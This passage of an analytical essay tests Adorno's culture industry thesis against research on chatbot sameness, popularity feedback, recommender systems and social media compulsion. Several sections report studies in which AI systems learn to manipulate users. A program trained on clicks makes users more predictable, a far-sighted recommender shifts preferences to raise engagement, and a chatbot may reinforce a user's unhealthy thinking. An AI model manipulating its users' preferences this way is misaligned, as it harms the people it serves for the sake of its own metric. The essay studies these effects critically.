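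The metaphors for time can be counted without a similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the models that Jiang's team tested. Schaeffer's team disputes Jiang's description of two clusters, rivers and weavers, because weaving appeared in only 3.3% of those answers. But one dominant metaphor is hardly more varied than two. Schaeffer's team also found that answers about time were among the least diverse across the twelve topics they tried, so this example makes the problem look worse than it usually is. Jiang and colleagues now describe their unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

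People have called time a river since Heraclitus. If 80% of human writers also used that metaphor, the models would only be imitating them well. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers online but gave up on using them because they suspected that most had come from chatbots.

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted to a Reddit writing forum in response to prompts. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, according to both human judges and software. A single model story could come close to a human one, but the models' stories as a set had less range. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were also more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences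 in how people and models structure their answers. Together with the counts of rivers, these findings are good evidence that current chatbots are less varied than people, though they don't show by how much.

Models from different companies may be growing more alike. Patel and colleagues gave two sets of creative tasks to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared models from different companies that came out at around the same time. On a task asking for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a shoe, the average distance between two models' answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang's 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each request only once. The cause is unknown, though the companies may have used overlapping data or trained on one another's outputs.

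Adorno's mechanism doesn't fit the timing well, because more companies were entering the market during those years, and on his account competition should loosen the standards. There is also no cartel that refuses to promote chatbots that give unusual answers. If the models are converging anyway, the explanation has to be how companies build them.

### A small preference for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer one such explanation in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that the people who rate answers during approval training tend to prefer typical text, a preference they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar and find easily read text more convincing. Adorno had made a similar claim about songs, that repetition leads to recognition and recognition to acceptance.

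To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness scores from a public set of ratings. They used a language model that had not yet had approval training to estimate how typical each answer was, since such a model gives higher probability to the kind of text it has seen most. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, and the result held with a second model.

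A bias too small to notice can narrow a chatbot's answers a great deal. Suppose three metaphors for time are equally good, and the original model uses the river 60% of the time, the thief 30% and the candle 10%. Let α be the weight that raters give to typicality, and β the penalty for drifting from the original model. Training then changes the shares according to

new share ∝ (old share)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

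The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. If α is 0.1, raters choose the river over the thief only about 52 times in 100. In the table, α stays at 0.1 and only the penalty changes.

| Metaphor | Before training | After training, β = 0.1 (γ = 2) | After training, β = 0.02 (γ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 60% | 78% | 98% |
| Thief | 30% | 20% | 2% |
| Candle | 10% | 2% | under 0.01% |
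| Effective number of metaphors | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The last row shows the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a common measure of diversity. It equals 3 when three options are equally common and falls towards 1 as one option takes over. As with the warm and blunt answers, a weak penalty turns a slight preference into a near-monopoly. Zhang's team found an α of about 0.6, but they calculated typicality per token (a word or piece of a word), so that figure can't be used directly in this example.

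Goodhart's law predicts this, since heavy optimization amplifies even a slight preference for typical answers in the ratings. Improving the reward model would not help, because a perfect model of the raters would copy their bias, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models matched the ratings less well when the answers were about equally good or when the raters disagreed. Training with these imperfect models may therefore also favour one answer over another that people like just as much.

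But most of the sameness probably starts before approval training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested two families of open models after each stage of training. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, before raters' preferences played any part. Later stages made them only a little more similar. The researchers also added a single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich to a model's training examples, then asked it for 100 metaphors about time. The model did not adopt the sandwich metaphor, and 48% of its answers were about rivers. It adopted the new metaphor only when they repeated the example five to seven times. A single extra example of an already popular metaphor made that metaphor much more common.

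So the model learned the river from its original text, and raters who prefer typical answers push it further in that direction. This explanation fits an experiment by Padmakumar and He, cited in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), in which people wrote less varied essays with an approval-trained model than with one without that training. It fits the culture industry thesis less well, because a model can pick up the river without any commercial pressure. Training also does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the text they are supposed to match.

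Users can recover part of the lost variety by asking differently. Zhang's method, which requests, say, five jokes with the probability of each, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the possible answers worked about as well. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet who avoids clichés, the answers became considerably more varied as measured by similarity scores, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Thennal and Hatzel also found that telling models what to avoid did little to diversify their stories. New wording is easier to get than new ideas, and Adorno made roughly the same point about jazz breaks.

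### What one user's rating can't contain

Suppose 100 pupils each ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time, and any competent metaphor is worth 1 to the pupil who gets it. The total value is 100 whether all of them get the river or twenty pupils get each of five different metaphors. But the effective number of metaphors is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. Surveying pupils about the value of their own metaphors would not reveal this difference, even if they answered honestly and thoughtfully, because it depends on how the metaphors compare across pupils.

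This failure is different from using a bad proxy. Goodhart's law explains why training moves a chatbot towards the river, but the move isn't a loss by that law if the river is as good as the thief for each person who asks. To detect a loss, the company needs a collective measure calculated from many people's answers at once.

An engineer might reply that the harm is still individual if we count the teacher, who has to read about 100 rivers, as a user. Admissions officers are in a similar position. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that Moon and colleagues analysed 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. The engineer is right that these readers lose something, but they weren't using the chatbot, so the company has no ratings from them. It certainly has none from people who would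 have liked an idea that nobody came up with.

Once the company has a collective measure, it can make diversity another target and look for a proxy for it, and the Goodhart diagnosis applies again. The culture industry thesis still contributes the reason to measure the whole output, even though Adorno's explanation of how the sameness arises fits chatbots badly.

It helps less with choosing a measure. Varied answers are useful in brainstorming but unwanted in arithmetic, and people may want to have some music or films in common. In *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) worry that personalization leaves a population with no shared culture. They propose a score for how well a recommender familiarizes the whole population with usually neglected kinds of work, such as films by women or music from outside the West. In tests on films, music and books, this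 score captured something that the usual measures of accuracy, diversity and fairness did not.

A service that played the same neglected Malian and Peruvian records to everybody would do well on Ferraro's score but badly on any measure of how much listeners differ. Spotify's podcast experiment suggests the opposite outcome, with many niches and little in common between listeners. Ferraro and colleagues want human editors, answerable to a wider community, to choose the neglected categories. Adorno might have been suspicious of these editors, but a company that relies on engagement figures instead has also made a choice.

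## Demand shaped by the system that measures it

Companies that rank content by engagement treat engagement figures as evidence of what people want. But if their recommendations also change what people want, the figures partly reflect the companies' own influence. A company could then measure demand accurately and still be wrong to cite the figures as proof that it only serves the public.

Adorno and Horkheimer accused Hollywood of running a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need", in which the need arises after the product and then becomes the reason to make more of it. In their example, the studios led the public to prefer Mickey Rooney to Greta Garbo, then made Rooney films because the public preferred him.

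Horkheimer and Adorno accept that people really do call for Mickey Rooney and that the industry obeys, even when a studio loses money on its contract with a fading star. They place the industry's power in "its identification with a manufactured need". This claim is subtler than saying that companies force unwanted films on people, and harder to test, because ticket sales could be the same whether the industry created the need or found it.

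### Supply, promotion and taste

The circle combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that supply limits choice. If the only cinema in town is showing a Rooney film, people who would rather see Garbo may buy a ticket anyway. The second is that promotion raises demand. Both films may be showing, but more people try Rooney's because his name is on every poster. The third and boldest is that exposure changes taste, so that someone who once preferred Garbo likes Rooney better after seeing ten of his films. Adorno and Horkheimer make this claim too when they write that people learned what to expect from the films they had already seen.

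Ticket sales can't separate these three effects, since each would raise them. A better test would offer people both films some time later, with the same price and visibility. Anyone who went back to Garbo had watched Rooney only because they had few options or because his films were promoted more. If people who used to choose Garbo now chose Rooney, while a similar group who had not seen his films still chose Garbo, exposure would have changed their taste.

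### Eight histories of the same songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested a kind of promotion while holding supply fixed. Its 14,341 participants used Music Lab, a website that ran in 2004 and 2005 and offered everyone the same 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to as many as they liked, rate them and download any they wanted.

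In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine copies of the market. In one copy, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, called worlds, they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads, so the researchers could see how the same songs fared in eight separate histories. Outside an experiment, nobody can rerun history to see whether Harry Potter would still be a hit.

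The first experiment arranged the songs in a randomly ordered grid. The second listed them in a column with the most downloaded song at the top. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) report the results for the worlds with visible download counts and measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all.

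| Worlds with visible download counts | Random grid | Column ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality between songs (Gini coefficient) | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In the second experiment, the market without counts had a Gini coefficient of only 0.19. Ranking the songs by downloads therefore made the winners much bigger, although nobody had changed the songs or paid to advertise them. The winners also differed from world to world. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's "quality" by its popularity among people who chose without seeing the counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere.

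A third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, suggests that the audience still mattered. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment. With the new audience, it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. These participants also listened to about twice as many songs each, and success seems to have become more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to go unnoticed when people tried more of them.

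*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) argues that the download counts affected only which songs people tried, not which ones they liked. In its model, a visitor first picks a song to hear, guided by its title, its position on the screen and its download count. The visitor then decides whether to download it, with a probability that depends on the song alone. A simulation of this model gave an average Gini coefficient of 0.52 for the second experiment, compared with the actual figure of 0.51.

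This is decent evidence that promotion was enough to produce the inequality, but it doesn't rule out that the counts also changed people's judgement of the songs. In the second experiment, people who saw counts downloaded 40% of the songs they listened to, compared with 38% for people who did not, and in the third the figures were 19% and 14%. The counts may have led people to better songs, as Krumme's model allows, or made the same songs sound slightly better. Each person could take part only once, so Music Lab provides no evidence about taste after months of exposure.

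### False hits

The download counts in these experiments were true. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes another version of the market, with 12,207 participants. To test the effect of false counts, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking, so that new visitors saw the least downloaded songs listed as the most popular, and vice versa.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The experiment came close to staging a vote that the industry "has itself inspired", since the researchers invented the early result and later visitors voted for it. But the inverted ranking did not hold for the market as a whole, partly because the best songs eventually recovered. A promoter able to falsify popularity in this way could have made hits of many ordinary songs but would have struggled to keep an excellent one unpopular permanently.

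*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen even if most people follow the crowd. If enough people choose what they think is best, their choices raise its count, which gives later visitors a reason to try it. In Krumme's simulation, after 100,000 listens, people were downloading about 51 of every 100 songs they heard, up from 39 in a market of the original size, because they were finding better songs. The Gini coefficient also rose to 0.69, so a market can get better at finding good songs while the others get a smaller share of it.

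Music Lab could not show how producers would have responded, because the bands had already recorded their songs. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) examined this question in an experiment where participants built on one another's images, and some could see how popular each image was. Those who could see it preferred to build on the popular ones and made less disruptive changes. Variety fell and the images took longer to improve. So even without a studio giving orders, popularity figures can narrow what people make as well as what they choose, much as studios copied the last hit.

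### Predictions that confirm themselves

Software companies act on predictions, and acting on a prediction can change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model, writing D(θ) for the data that appear once a company uses a model with settings θ. One goal is then a performatively stable model, which would stay the same if retrained on the data it produces. Another is a performatively optimal model, meaning that no other model would make smaller errors when each is judged on the data it produces.

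Their example is a biased coin, but the same arithmetic works for a sitcom. Suppose 60% of comedy fans would watch it if the service predicted 50%, and the service promotes it harder the more confident it is. Each extra point in the prediction raises the share who watch by a quarter of a point:

share who watch = 60 + 0.25 × (prediction − 50)

If the service predicts that 60% of the fans will watch, 62.5% do. After retraining, it predicts 62.5%, and 63.1% watch. With further retraining, both numbers settle at 63.3%. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would then find no error, although 3.3% of the fans watch only because the service predicted more than 50%.

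The service does slightly better than the stable prediction if it predicts 70%, which brings 65% of fans to the sitcom. That prediction is five points too high, but the total squared error falls from 0.232 to 0.230 because individual choices are easier to predict when the group is further from an even split. A program optimized only for accurate prediction can therefore reduce its error by pushing people away from an even split.

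Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the model's effect on the data is small enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise it may never converge. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a similar result for generative models that learn from their own output, which converge if that output is a small enough part of the training data.

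Not all predictions that affect outcomes confirm themselves. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who predict an illness in the hope of preventing it, and so succeed when the prediction fails. The sitcom arithmetic also doesn't show why more people watched. They may have come to like comedy more, or the service may have put the sitcom at the top of the screen.

### Following a taste or moving it

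To model a change in taste itself, let p be where a person's taste lies between 0, for long documentaries, and 1, for short comic clips. Let x be the kind of video the service shows. Each day, taste moves part of the way towards what the person has watched:

p(t+1) = p(t) + a(x(t) − p(t))

The number a is the strength of the influence. If a is 0.1, a day's viewing closes a tenth of the gap between the person's taste and the videos shown.

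Suppose the person starts at 0.2, so they mostly like documentaries. The service has far more good clips than good documentaries, which makes a taste for clips easier to satisfy. In this invented example, the person's viewing time in minutes is

minutes = 20 + 20x − 40(x − p)²

The term 20x is the advantage of clips, and the last term is the time lost when what the service shows doesn't match the person's taste. The table compares a service that shows exactly what the person likes, one that picks whatever will hold them longest today, and one that shows only clips from the start.

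| Service | Taste on day 1 | Taste on day 11 | Taste on day 21 | Minutes on day 1 | Minutes on day 11 | Minutes on day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows taste (x = p) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Maximizes today's minutes (x = p + 0.25) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 26.5 | 31.5 | 36.5 |
| Shows only clips (x = 1) | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 14.4 | 36.9 | 39.6 |

The service that shows only clips loses almost ten minutes on the first day. But by day 7 its total viewing time has passed that of the service that follows taste, and by day 12 that of the service that maximizes today's minutes. A company that compared the three after a weekend would drop the clips, which it would have kept if it had waited a month.

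The service that maximizes the minutes a person spends on it today also changes that person's taste. Showing something slightly closer to clips than the person would choose always increases those minutes a little, and the person's taste then shifts toward clips. Engineers can therefore change people's preferences without intending to and without building a program that optimizes for later results.

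A survey on day 21 would reveal little. The person who has seen only clips now has a taste of 0.90, so they watch for longer than ever because the videos match it closely. But judged by their day 1 taste, those clips were worth 14.4 minutes a day, while the service that follows taste would have given them 24.

These results depend on a. If a is 0, the clips get 14.4 minutes a day indefinitely, and the company has no reason to persist with them. The results also depend on whether taste recovers. If taste moved a tenth of the way back to its starting point each day, while still being pulled by the clips, showing only clips would raise it to 0.6 at most. If the service then went back to following taste, taste would fall to about 0.25 within 20 days. Researchers who stopped measuring on the last day of the clips would find a large but temporary change in taste.

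### How a program learns to change its users

The clip example leaves open whether a real program would discover the strategy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a program trained to predict clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. The paper uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a program's data that its own behaviour causes.

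A system can shape demand by changing who its users are as well as what each one likes. Suppose a service has 50 users who like documentaries and 50 who like clips, and 30 of the documentary viewers leave dissatisfied. The share of users who like clips rises from 50% to 71%, though nobody's taste has changed. A company that looked only at averages could mistake this change in its audience for a change in taste.

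Krueger and colleagues built a simple test in which one action loses half a point in the current round and gains a whole point in the next. They set the program to maximize only its score in the current round, and in its ordinary form it usually didn't take the action. Then they trained populations of copies side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth of each population with copies of the best fifth. Many of these populations learned to take the action, though their objective hadn't changed, because selection favored copies whose earlier actions had raised their later scores.

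They also simulated a news service whose readers grew more interested in any topic at the top of the page, and more or less loyal depending on how much they liked it. Competition between copies made the predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and further. They built the drift into the simulation, so it isn't evidence of whether real news readers behave this way. But it suggests that a company should worry about how it chooses between versions of a feed. If it tests several for a month on separate groups of users and keeps the most successful, it may select one that has made its users easier to please.

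Rotating the copies between environments largely removed the problem in the simple tests, because a copy that invested in its users left the benefit to the next copy. Rotation didn't work well in the news simulation.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied a program that plans ahead. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the recommendations could satisfy more easily. The researchers scored each program by the users' current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The researchers called this last set "natural" preferences.

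| Total score by | Short-sighted program | Far-sighted program | Far-sighted program with a penalty for shifting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted program did best on engagement and worst by the two other standards. The penalty reduced its engagement by almost a third, but its choices then suited both the original users and the users as they might have become. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement, and users whose preferences followed a known formula. They contributed a way to check a recommender before launch, by training a second model on past behaviour to forecast how users would change.

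Two years later, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which preferences a program should serve. They imagine a user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. After seeing it, he becomes a believer and rates each further one at +100. Three rounds total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a program that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will make him a believer.

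Serving only Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if he already believes in conspiracies when he signs up, the program will keep supplying him with conspiracy content even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, currently approves of. If he approves of unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot may encourage them just when he was about to question them.

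"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of combining a person's past, present and future preferences. Each either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the AI system often can't act. Part of the difficulty is that the same numbers could describe a harmful change in preferences or a person who dislikes opera at first and later loves it. A company therefore needs some other standard for judging a changed preference.

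Their argument covers many forms of approval training, which usually treat preferences as fixed. But a chatbot has an incentive to change its users' preferences only if the company rewards it over a long enough period or chooses between versions by users' later ratings. The incentive is much weaker if the company trains the chatbot on raters' one-time comparisons of single answers.

### What happens to real people

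There is very little field evidence that recommendations change people's tastes in a lasting way. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Two years later, Pappalardo and colleagues reviewed 144 studies of recommenders and sorted the outcomes into nine kinds, including diversity, polarization, inequality and volume, but none was a lasting change of taste. The closest is radicalization, which covers people moving towards an extreme but not, for example, someone who slowly loses patience for long films.

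Studies of diversity can't show whether recommendations change people's tastes. When Spotify gave people personalized podcast recommendations, each person listened to a narrower range of podcasts, but perhaps only because the recommended ones were promoted to them. To detect a change in taste, Spotify would have had to remove the recommendations and see what people chose.

More recent experiments with real people have found changes in attitude, which is at least a related effect. In the study by Cheng's team, a flattering chatbot made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel. Stray's team rearranged people's feeds, which left Americans slightly less polarized. But certainty about a quarrel is not a taste, and we can't tell from either result whether the change would last a year after the experiment ended.

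Platforms could run the missing experiment more easily than anyone. They could assign people to different recommendations for some months, then give everyone the same neutral selection and watch what each group chose. Outside researchers rarely have the access to do this, and Pappalardo and colleagues note that platforms restrict access even to the results of their own tests. A clean comparison would also be difficult on a social network, because people in one group see and react to what the other group shares. This would tend to make the groups more alike and hide a real effect.

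Nobody yet knows the value of *a* for an ordinary user. It may be close to zero for someone who has loved the same kind of music for thirty years and much higher for a twelve-year-old with a new phone. The lack of evidence doesn't justify assuming that *a* is zero for everyone, and critics can't assume that a rise in viewing means people have changed.

### Where the starting taste came from

The technical models remove the simplest reason to consider retroactive need a distinctive idea. An engineer whose model lets preferences change can predict the same effect and state the conditions for it. Taste must respond to exposure, and the company must benefit from changing taste or at least change it unintentionally. Adorno and Horkheimer had the idea about 75 years earlier, but they stated no conditions under which it would fail.

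Adorno and Horkheimer also overstated how far the industry shapes demand when they wrote that it had already suppressed any need that might resist its control. Music Lab's listeners were not simply choosing whatever the screen promoted. The best songs recovered even after the ranking was reversed, and Dante's ballad did well once a different audience arrived.

Their argument is much stronger as a warning about what counts as a justification. A company can't defend its ranking by citing popularity that the ranking helped to produce, just as the service in the sitcom example can't defend itself by citing its perfect predictions. The warning applies even if no one's taste has changed, because promotion alone can make something popular, and the evidence for this effect is strong.

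Adorno and Horkheimer would have had an answer about the ballad, too, since Music Lab's participants brought tastes developed over years of listening to the radio and buying records. The technical models have a similar gap. They start when a user meets a recommender and take the user's taste at that moment as given, as in the worked example, where the person starts at 0.2. Adorno and Horkheimer wanted to know how people had come to want such things, and they looked for the answer in the whole output of an industry and in the working day.

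An engineer could extend the equation to cover this by letting x stand for everything a person watches on every service and letting producers respond to p. But one company's records don't contain that information, and its absence affects the baseline that Carroll and colleagues call "natural", which they estimate from random recommendations. Suppose producers have learned that clips do well, and 90% of the catalogue now consists of clips. A random selection has an average x of 0.9, so a person who began at 0.2 will drift towards 0.9 without a recommender steering them, and a company using this baseline would record the change as natural.

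## Use against one's own judgement, and the question of real interests

People can say whether they approve of acting on a taste, even if nobody can trace where it came from. User surveys and the two-selves model both rely on that judgement to learn what is good for them. The culture industry chapter ends with the claim that consumers feel compelled to use products they see through, which complicates this approach. If the claim is right, people can judge a product soundly and keep using it anyway.

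In the chapter, Adorno and Horkheimer write that consumers are doubtful partly because they suspect they are being given less when something costs less, so they secretly reject the free concerts and prizes on the radio. In *Culture Industry Reconsidered* (1963), Adorno supposes that consumers' minds are split between the fun on offer and a poorly hidden doubt about it. He thinks they shut their eyes and approve, "in a kind of self-loathing". But he also credits their mistrust with keeping them from seeing the world as the films present it.

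### The royal wedding

Adorno later had some evidence about actual viewers. In 1966 Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands married Claus von Amsberg, a junior German diplomat. German television and radio covered the wedding, and the illustrated weeklies wrote about it constantly. The Institute for Social Research, by then back in Frankfurt, interviewed members of the public about it. Adorno described the results in *Free Time*, a radio lecture he gave shortly before his death in 1969.

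The researchers expected people to take the wedding as seriously as the media did, and in particular to show "personalization", the habit of overrating famous individuals and their private lives compared with the social forces that shape how people live. They asked for immediate reactions, then added control questions about the wedding's political significance. As expected, people's immediate reactions showed that they had enjoyed a unique event unlike anything in their daily lives. But when they answered the control questions, many of the same people were suddenly realistic and judged the wedding's political and social importance critically.

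Adorno concluded that the expectations had been too simple, and called the study almost a textbook example of how research can correct critical theory. He said people accept what the industry gives them, but with a reservation, and perhaps don't quite believe in it. In his view, the industry had not fully taken over their minds, because their "real interests" were still strong enough to resist it within limits. He saw this as a chance for *Mündigkeit*, the maturity to think for oneself.

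*Adorno on film and mass culture* (Andrae, 1979) treats the lecture as a retraction of the theory of total manipulation, which is only partly right. Adorno did give up the idea that the industry controls its audience completely, but he had been saying since 1944 that consumers saw through its products. He changed his interpretation of their doubt. In 1944 he took it as proof that advertising had triumphed, since people bought the products anyway, and by 1969 he took it as a reason for hope. If the same interview answers can support either conclusion, they can't show which is right.

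The evidence is also thin. Adorno didn't report what proportion of people gave realistic answers, and he warned that his conclusions might be hasty because the Institute had postponed the full analysis. The two sets of answers also don't conflict. A football supporter can be thrilled by a cup final while knowing that it has little practical importance. To show that people feel compelled, researchers would have to find them acting against their own judgement, and several recent experiments have looked for this.

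### Limits that people set for themselves

Economists usually define addiction by habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow. A self-control problem leads people to use more today than they would have chosen in advance. To measure both, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 for *Digital Addiction* (2021) and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

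The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 fewer minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 fewer in the next three. This is good evidence of habit, though it concerns how long people used the apps, not what they liked to see there.

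Some participants, chosen in a separate random draw, received a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use the tool, yet their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and 78% still had limits that constrained them in the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool, which they would have had little reason to do if their use already matched their plans.

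Allcott and his co-authors then used a model to estimate what would happen if people had no self-control problems. Use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, because using the apps less would also weaken the habit. That figure depends on assumptions about demand and how quickly habits fade, whereas the 22 minutes come directly from the experiment.

Participants differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. "Consumers feel compelled" is therefore too strong as a claim about consumers in general, but it describes some of them fairly well.

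The brief also contradicts Adorno's remark that people cling to satisfactions "which are none at all". Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs the average person $4.62 over three weeks, but they don't conclude that social media does its users more harm than good. People can overuse something and still be sorry to lose it. Paying participants to cut back improved a well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they concentrated better, but had no clear effect on happiness or depression.

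The participants volunteered through online advertisements early in the pandemic, and the surveys helped them set limits that matched their stated ideal. A similar tool hidden in a settings menu would probably reduce use much less. Still, if people can reduce their use this much with a simple tool, the compulsion is weaker than the culture industry chapter suggests.

### When everyone else is there

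A personal time limit doesn't help someone who stays on an app because their friends are there. Adorno describes a similar pressure in *Free Time*. He writes that dozing in the blazing sun is not at all enjoyable, but that employees who return from holiday without a tan can expect colleagues to ask whether they have been away. Everyone might therefore sunbathe even if nobody liked it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for a trap of this kind among American college students. They describe the experiment and its policy implications in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). More than 1,000 students put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To make the answers count, the researchers said they would later draw a sum at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it.

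| Average value placed on a four-week deactivation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs if the researchers ask the other participants to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for every participant on campus to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |
| What students would pay for this on average, counting non-users | $43 | $9 |

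Simple arithmetic shows how the first and third rows can both be true. If the average TikTok user's well-being is 0 when nobody on campus has the app, it is −24 when everyone does, since the user would pay $24 to be rid of it. Leaving alone would lower it by another $55, to −79. The user therefore has a good reason to stay, even though they would be better off if the whole campus left. For Instagram, the figures are −6 and −53. The calculation assumes that amounts from separate questions can be added.

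In the third row, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on having the app on their campus, although the first row alone would suggest that TikTok was worth $55 a month to its users.

But when Bursztyn and colleagues asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. The large gap for TikTok suggests that some students would welcome a month's break without wanting to abolish the app. Only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without a maps app, so the students' answers don't just reflect a general dislike of technology. We don't know how far the results apply to non-students.

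Some users stayed on a platform even though they wished everyone could leave it. The most common reason they gave researchers was fear of missing out, which was the main motive for 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. In the 1944 chapter, people offered culture as a free gift "rush in lest they miss something", though nobody knows exactly what they might miss.

These students gave two considered judgements, which makes it hard to take the target from people's considered judgement. Most would want money to leave on their own, and many would pay for everyone to leave. A company that asks each user about their own feed will learn only about the first judgement, and it can't act on the second by changing one person's feed. Collective arrangements can act on the second. Allcott and colleagues describe one called Wait Until 8th, an American pledge by parents not to give their children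 smartphones before the end of eighth grade, which takes effect only once ten families in the same grade and school have signed.

The experiment supports the claim that users are "compelled" better than the rest of the culture industry thesis. A network run by a charity could trap its users in the same way without standardizing content or trying to manipulate them.

### Liking less and wanting more

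Psychologists distinguish between liking something, the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether something similar happens with chatbots that behave like companions.

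The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal calculations outsiders can change. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the model seek a relationship more strongly when added to those calculations and less strongly when subtracted. They used it to create five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and disclosed more about themselves as the conversation went on. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

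After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people were tiring of the warm versions and growing to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Yet at the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

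Approval training usually relies on single interactions, when a warm manner is most appealing. A survey after a month would better estimate what people enjoy here. But it would not settle which answer to trust if the same person enjoyed the chatbot less but missed it more.

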